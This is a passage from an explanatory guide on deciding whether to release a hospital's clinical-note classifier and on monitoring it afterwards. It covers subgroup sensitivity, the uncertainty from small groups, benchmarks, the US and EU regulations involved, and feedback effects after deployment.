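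In the example, if the label "not urgent" made clinicians less attentive and they caught 40% of the patients the model missed instead of 80%, 270 people in the majority and 120 in the minority would still be missed, three times as many as planned. Clinicians could judge each message before seeing the model's label, which avoids the influence but saves less time. A hospital can also measure the catch rate by slipping realistic urgent messages, marked "not urgent", into the queue. It would need roughly 246 of these messages in each group to estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points.

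## Deciding on release and watching the model afterwards

An audit produces dozens of numbers, many of them uncertain, and the hospital still has to decide whether to switch the model on. A written record that includes the gaps in the audit makes it harder to overlook a group for which it produced almost no evidence.

### The release file

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that reads the nursing notes from a patient's first day on a ward. It flags patients who may soon need intensive care, and a nurse from the emergency team visits each flagged patient. Before the audit, the hospital decided that the model must find at least 70% of the patients who go on to need intensive care in every group. The file covers six months of tests.

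| Entry | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults on general wards. A flag adds a nurse's visit and never replaces usual checks |
| System | Model version, threshold of 10%, first-day nursing notes only |
| Outcome | Transfer to intensive care or death within 48 hours, from ward records |
| No interpreter needed | 600 patients with the outcome, 82% found (95% interval 79% to 85%) |
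| Interpreter needed | 20 patients with the outcome, 75% found (51% to 91%) |
| Edit tests | Deleting "interpreter" changed 9 of 400 answers, and a control edit changed 8 |
| External result | 310 patients with the outcome at a second hospital, 78% found. Only six needed an interpreter |
| Repairs tried | Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10%, which raised false alarms from 2% to 20% of patients who stayed well |
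| No conclusion possible | Patients who needed an interpreter, Native American patients (three with the outcome), patients with no recorded language |

The last row is the one most likely to go missing, because nobody has a result to put in it.

The file should also state whether the notes were written before or after staff suspected a problem. A model that scores well on notes written after a doctor has become worried may be useless an hour earlier, when the hospital most needs it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that hospitals specify how they will use the model, examine how its inputs and outcomes arise, and test it under conditions that match that use.

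### What published reports say about subgroups

Reporting standards already ask for much of what goes in this file. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of prediction models, asks authors to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. It also asks how they addressed fairness and whether they assessed the outcome the same way across groups. TRIPOD-LLM adapts the checklist to language models and adds items such as the model's version and the prompts. STANDING Together, a set of 29 recommendations on health datasets, asks people who document a dataset to describe who is in it and who is missing. It asks people who use the data to name the groups at risk in advance and compare performance between them.

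These are reporting standards, and they set no minimum sensitivity or number of patients. A study can therefore meet them by accurately reporting an interval too wide to be useful.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 AI devices that US regulators had authorized and found clinical performance studies for 505. Of those 505 devices, 29% had results by sex and 23% had studies that addressed age groups. A hospital that buys a model will therefore often have to produce the subgroup results itself.

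### A decision about 20 patients

In the example, the model found 15 of the 20 patients who needed an interpreter, or 75%, above the hospital's minimum of 70%. But a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would find at least 15 of 20 about one time in eight. The result is compatible with both a good model and one that misses half of these patients.

More data would settle the question slowly. To have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 70% when it is really 80%, the hospital needs

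n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]²,

or about 152 patients with the outcome. It sees 40 a year who need an interpreter, so the remaining 132 would take more than three years. Four hospitals of the same size could collect them in ten months.

Meanwhile, the hospital has to decide whether to release the model. Suppose that without it, staff recognize 60% of deteriorating patients in time, whatever language the patients speak. With the model, staff reach every flagged patient in time, but they worry less about unflagged patients and recognize only 40% of the deteriorating patients it misses. A daily review of unflagged patients by a senior nurse would raise that 40% to 80%. The table shows how many patients a year staff would recognize too late, for three possible values of the model's sensitivity among patients who need an interpreter.

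| Option | Interpreter, 51% | Interpreter, 75% | Interpreter, 91% | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model, or only collect data | 16 | 16 | 16 | 480 |
| Use it only for patients without an interpreter | 16 | 16 | 16 | 130 |
| Use it for everyone | 12 | 6 | 2 | 130 |
| Use it for everyone, and review unflagged patients who need an interpreter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 130 |

Review is the best option here, and it is practical because the group is small. About 300 patients who need an interpreter go unflagged each year, or six a week. Reviewing everyone else would add 170 a week. The hospital can collect its data during the review.

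On these assumptions, leaving the group out does worse than using the model for everyone, even if the model finds only half of the group's deteriorating patients. This holds if staff still recognize at least 18% of those it misses.

The answer changes if the hospital uses the model to withdraw care. Suppose unflagged patients lost their overnight checks, and staff recognized only 10% of the patients the model missed in time. At a sensitivity of 51%, each year staff would recognize 18 patients too late, compared with 16 without the model. The interval would then be wide enough to justify rejecting the model for this group. A tool that patients use directly is often closer to this case, because nobody reviews its answers.

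The 40% and 80% in this example are guesses, and they matter as much as the model's sensitivity. The hospital should write them in the file as assumptions and measure them after release. It should also write down what would reverse the decision, such as a sensitivity below 60% after 60 patients, and who has the authority to switch the model off.

### Whether a benchmark can justify release

Developers often offer a benchmark score, a result on a fixed public set of tasks, in place of local evidence. *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* (Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a score can help to identify promising models but can never justify using one on patients. The paper does not reject benchmarks altogether, and its first author, Haoran Zhang, also worked on the benchmark that contains MIMICNotes, according to the publication list at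 MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues begin by noting that many models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They want more prospective studies, which follow a model's use on new patients, and policies that reward developers for producing clinical evidence. In the abstract of an earlier version, titled *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, they made the weaker claim that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness.

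Mismatches of this kind show that scores can mislead. To show that no benchmark could be good enough, one needs a reason why a fixed dataset must leave something out. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, supply one, although they wrote their paper separately and not as a reply. They divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that patients ask questions the way doctors do, and a better benchmark can correct them. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, and only studies of behavior can test those. The gap between benchmark and real performance is then roughly the sum of what each false assumption contributes:

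R(deployment) − R(benchmark) = Σ Γ_a.

They apply this to a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to assess medical scenarios.

| Test | Correct condition identified | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions, one message, complete information | 95% | |
| Patients' questions, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' questions, several messages | 64% | 19 points |
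| People deciding with the model's help | 34% | 30 points |

About half of the drop came from the task, so a more realistic benchmark could have revealed that half. Raman and colleagues attribute the other half to outcome assumptions, but they calculated it by subtraction, so it also includes the effect of anything else that differed in the trial. They acknowledge that the numbers come from one study and may not generalize. On the choice of where to seek care, the models scored 56% alone and people using them scored 44%. This 12-point gap is much smaller, and that choice matters more for safety.

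Raman and colleagues also answer the possible objection that these tests cost too much. They argue that a few samples of real use are enough to check the task assumptions. That is true for an average, but much less so for subgroups, where a few samples yield intervals like the one for the 20 patients above. Another objection is that benchmarks have worked well elsewhere in machine learning. Raman and colleagues reply that developers can test a program safely before anyone relies on it, whereas no dataset contains the patient's reaction to advice.

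Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) put more faith in improving the tests. In *Position: Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, they argue that researchers can check empirically whether a medical benchmark measures the real task it stands for. This is compatible with the view of Zhang and colleagues if a valid benchmark is used to reject models. Even then, two problems would remain. According to *Position: The Open Benchmark Paradox Must Be Resolved through Sovereign Medical Evaluation*, models have often already seen the public test data. This is a particular concern for MIMIC because so many medical language models were trained on it. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that health benchmarks systematically leave out vulnerable populations and the interpretation of clinical documents, the two things an audit of a clinical-note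 classifier is about.

Some benchmark makers now restrict the clinical use of their benchmarks. The terms of *MedCTA* (2026), a set of 107 tasks for medical AI agents, prohibit using it as grounds for patient triage without independent clinical validation and regulatory review.

If a model misses most deaths in some group on MIMIC notes, a hospital has good reason to ask for a repair before spending money on a trial. But good results on those notes don't establish how the model will perform on the hospital's own wards.

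### US device law

Whether a classifier needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends largely on who uses it and how urgently. By law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as hourly pulse readings.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as a discharge summary, or other medical information, such as guidelines.
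3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not mainly rely on the software.

A classifier that reads only notes usually meets the first two criteria easily, but the others are harder to meet. The FDA considers software a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, because it supports an urgent decision. The hospital's model in the example would probably count as a device for the same reason. By contrast, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if a professional reviews the estimate for planning and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

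The guidance also covers subgroups. The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the fourth criterion describe their data in enough detail for professionals to judge whether the data represent their patients, including by sex and ethnicity. Developers should also describe the validation results, so that users can see which groups the model was never tested on or gives erratic results for. This is close to the last row of the release file. But the guidance is not binding, and following the recommendation is a way to stay outside device regulation, so it does not create a general duty to test subgroups.

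Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers can't use this exemption, however simple it is, because the third criterion covers only professionals. In practice the FDA doesn't actively regulate some of this software, including low-risk products covered by its separate guidance on general wellness. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) advises makers who want to qualify to avoid anything that implies diagnosis or medical management. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added AI-written wellness advice to its glucose sensors and said it needed no submission. It also describes an FDA pilot that lets participants market their products without prior authorization while they collect data. One participant is a company whose AI voice agent provides therapy by telephone. A tool that tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to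 hospital is much harder to present as a wellness product.

The FDA has no specific rules yet for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. According to Katten (2026), a law firm, the paper proposes grading devices by clinical significance and autonomy. It also suggests a "competency assessment" modeled on physician training, with benchmarks followed by clinical confirmation. Benchmarks would have a formal role but would not be sufficient alone, so the proposal conflicts less with the position paper than it first appears to. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to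 prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### Discrimination, transparency and the EU

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and nearly every US hospital receives it. A 2024 rule applies the law to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. They had until May 2025 to comply.

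This wording doesn't fit a clinical-note classifier well. The classifier may infer race from the text even without a field for race, so a hospital that checks only the list of inputs could miss this. The general ban on discrimination applies either way. The ban also affects the decision about the 20 patients, because withholding a useful model from people who need an interpreter could raise questions about national-origin discrimination.

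Since January 2025, federal rules have required suppliers of certified health record systems to show hospitals 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including how they validated it and what they did about fairness. The rules do not require a hospital to publish anything about a model it built itself. In December 2025 the responsible federal office proposed dropping these requirements, so a hospital should check the current text before counting on receiving this information.

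The EU's AI Act goes further, but the relevant duties don't apply yet. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases and, where appropriate, state in the instructions how the system performs for specific groups. Hospitals that use such a system will have to monitor it and keep its logs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency patient triage, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

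| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires on groups | Patient-facing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Makers of devices | No general subgroup test in the decision-support guidance | Covered as devices, though the FDA does not enforce its requirements for some low-risk ones |
| Section 1557 | Hospitals and others with federal funds | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | Covered if a hospital uses the tool to support care decisions, but probably not a consumer chatbot |
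| Record software rules | Suppliers of certified systems | Facts about validation and fairness | Mostly not, since the information goes to hospitals |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Bias checks, and group performance where appropriate | Covered if high-risk, whoever reads the output |

Most of these rules may not apply to a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical purposes, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Such a chatbot can therefore be less regulated than tools used under closer clinical supervision.

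### Monitoring each group after release

Once the model is live, the hospital should continue the log from the silent trial and add whether staff saw each flag, what they did about it and how long they took. It should also record the exact model version. *RESPClinBench* (2026), a benchmark for lung specialists, recommends repeating the validation after every update. This is harder with a general-purpose model, because the supplier may change it without involving the hospital. A fixed set of test notes, including the edited ones, lets the hospital rerun its main checks within a day of a change.

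Some warning signs show up within days because they don't depend on outcomes, such as a sudden change in the share of a group's patients whom the model flags, or in the share whose notes arrive too late to score. Sensitivity takes longer to measure, and calculating it too early can be misleading. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the patients who die in the first week are mostly the sickest, whom the model finds most easily, so sensitivity looks too high at that point. The hospital should group patients by admission date and calculate sensitivity only once the full 30 days have passed for everyone in the group.

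Alarm thresholds have to account for group size. In the example, about 300 patients who don't need an interpreter deteriorate each quarter. If the hospital sets an alarm to go off when sensitivity for this group drops below 77.5%, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of quarters, and a real fall from 82% to 75% will trigger it 84% of the time.

Only ten patients per quarter deteriorate in the interpreter group. An alarm at four or fewer found out of ten also gives a false alarm in 2% of quarters, if true sensitivity is 75%. But a fall of seven points, to 68%, would trigger it in just 6% of quarters, and even a fall to 50% in only 38%. A running total uses the data more efficiently, because it doesn't start again each quarter:

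S ← max(0, S + w).

Here *w* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest result is at a sensitivity of 50% than at 75%. Each missed patient adds ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, and each patient found adds ln(0.50/0.75), or −0.41. With a limit of 2.5, four misses in a row would set off the alarm. The hospital can choose the limit by simulating how often it would cause false alarms. In a group this small, clinicians can also read the notes of every patient the model missed.

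A hospital that tests ten groups every quarter at the 2% significance level has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm a year. An alarm should therefore lead first to a review of cases, and the hospital should switch the model off only if the results cross a stricter limit set in advance.

### When the model changes its own evidence

A model can appear less accurate because it helps patients avoid the outcome it predicts. Suppose 40 patients in a group would need intensive care without early treatment, and the model flags 30 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. Early treatment then keeps 10 of the flagged patients out of intensive care, so they count as false alarms. The records show 30 patients who needed intensive care, 20 of whom the model flagged, and measured sensitivity falls to 67%.

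This can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose nurses respond faster in another group of the same size and keep 20 of its 30 flagged patients out of intensive care. The model flagged only 10 of the 20 patients who still go to intensive care, so its measured sensitivity is 50%, and it appears to work worst for the group that benefits most.

For this reason, recalculating accuracy isn't enough. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) discusses a widely used sepsis model from Epic, which supplies patient record software, and proposes comparing clinicians alone, the model alone and clinicians who receive the model's alerts. A useful check is whether the alerts identified patients who were not already receiving antibiotics. A hospital could introduce its model one ward at a time, use the wards still without it for comparison, and count how many patients in each group got help earlier.

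The model can also change the notes it uses as input. After it flags a patient, a nurse may write "deterioration alert, will monitor closely", and colleagues may copy the sentence for days, so the next prediction depends partly on the previous one. If the hospital retrains the model on these notes, the model will learn a new shortcut, that "alert" predicts intensive care. The shortcut will work worst for patients whom the old model failed to flag, because their notes never contain the word.

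The hospital can limit how much a retrained model learns from its own alerts by saving the notes as they stood at each prediction and retraining only on notes written before a patient's first flag. This leaves fewer notes on patients who were flagged early, so the hospital may have to add notes from before it introduced the model. It should also include "alert" and similar words in its edit tests. If deleting them changes many predictions, the model has started to rely on mentions of its own earlier alerts.
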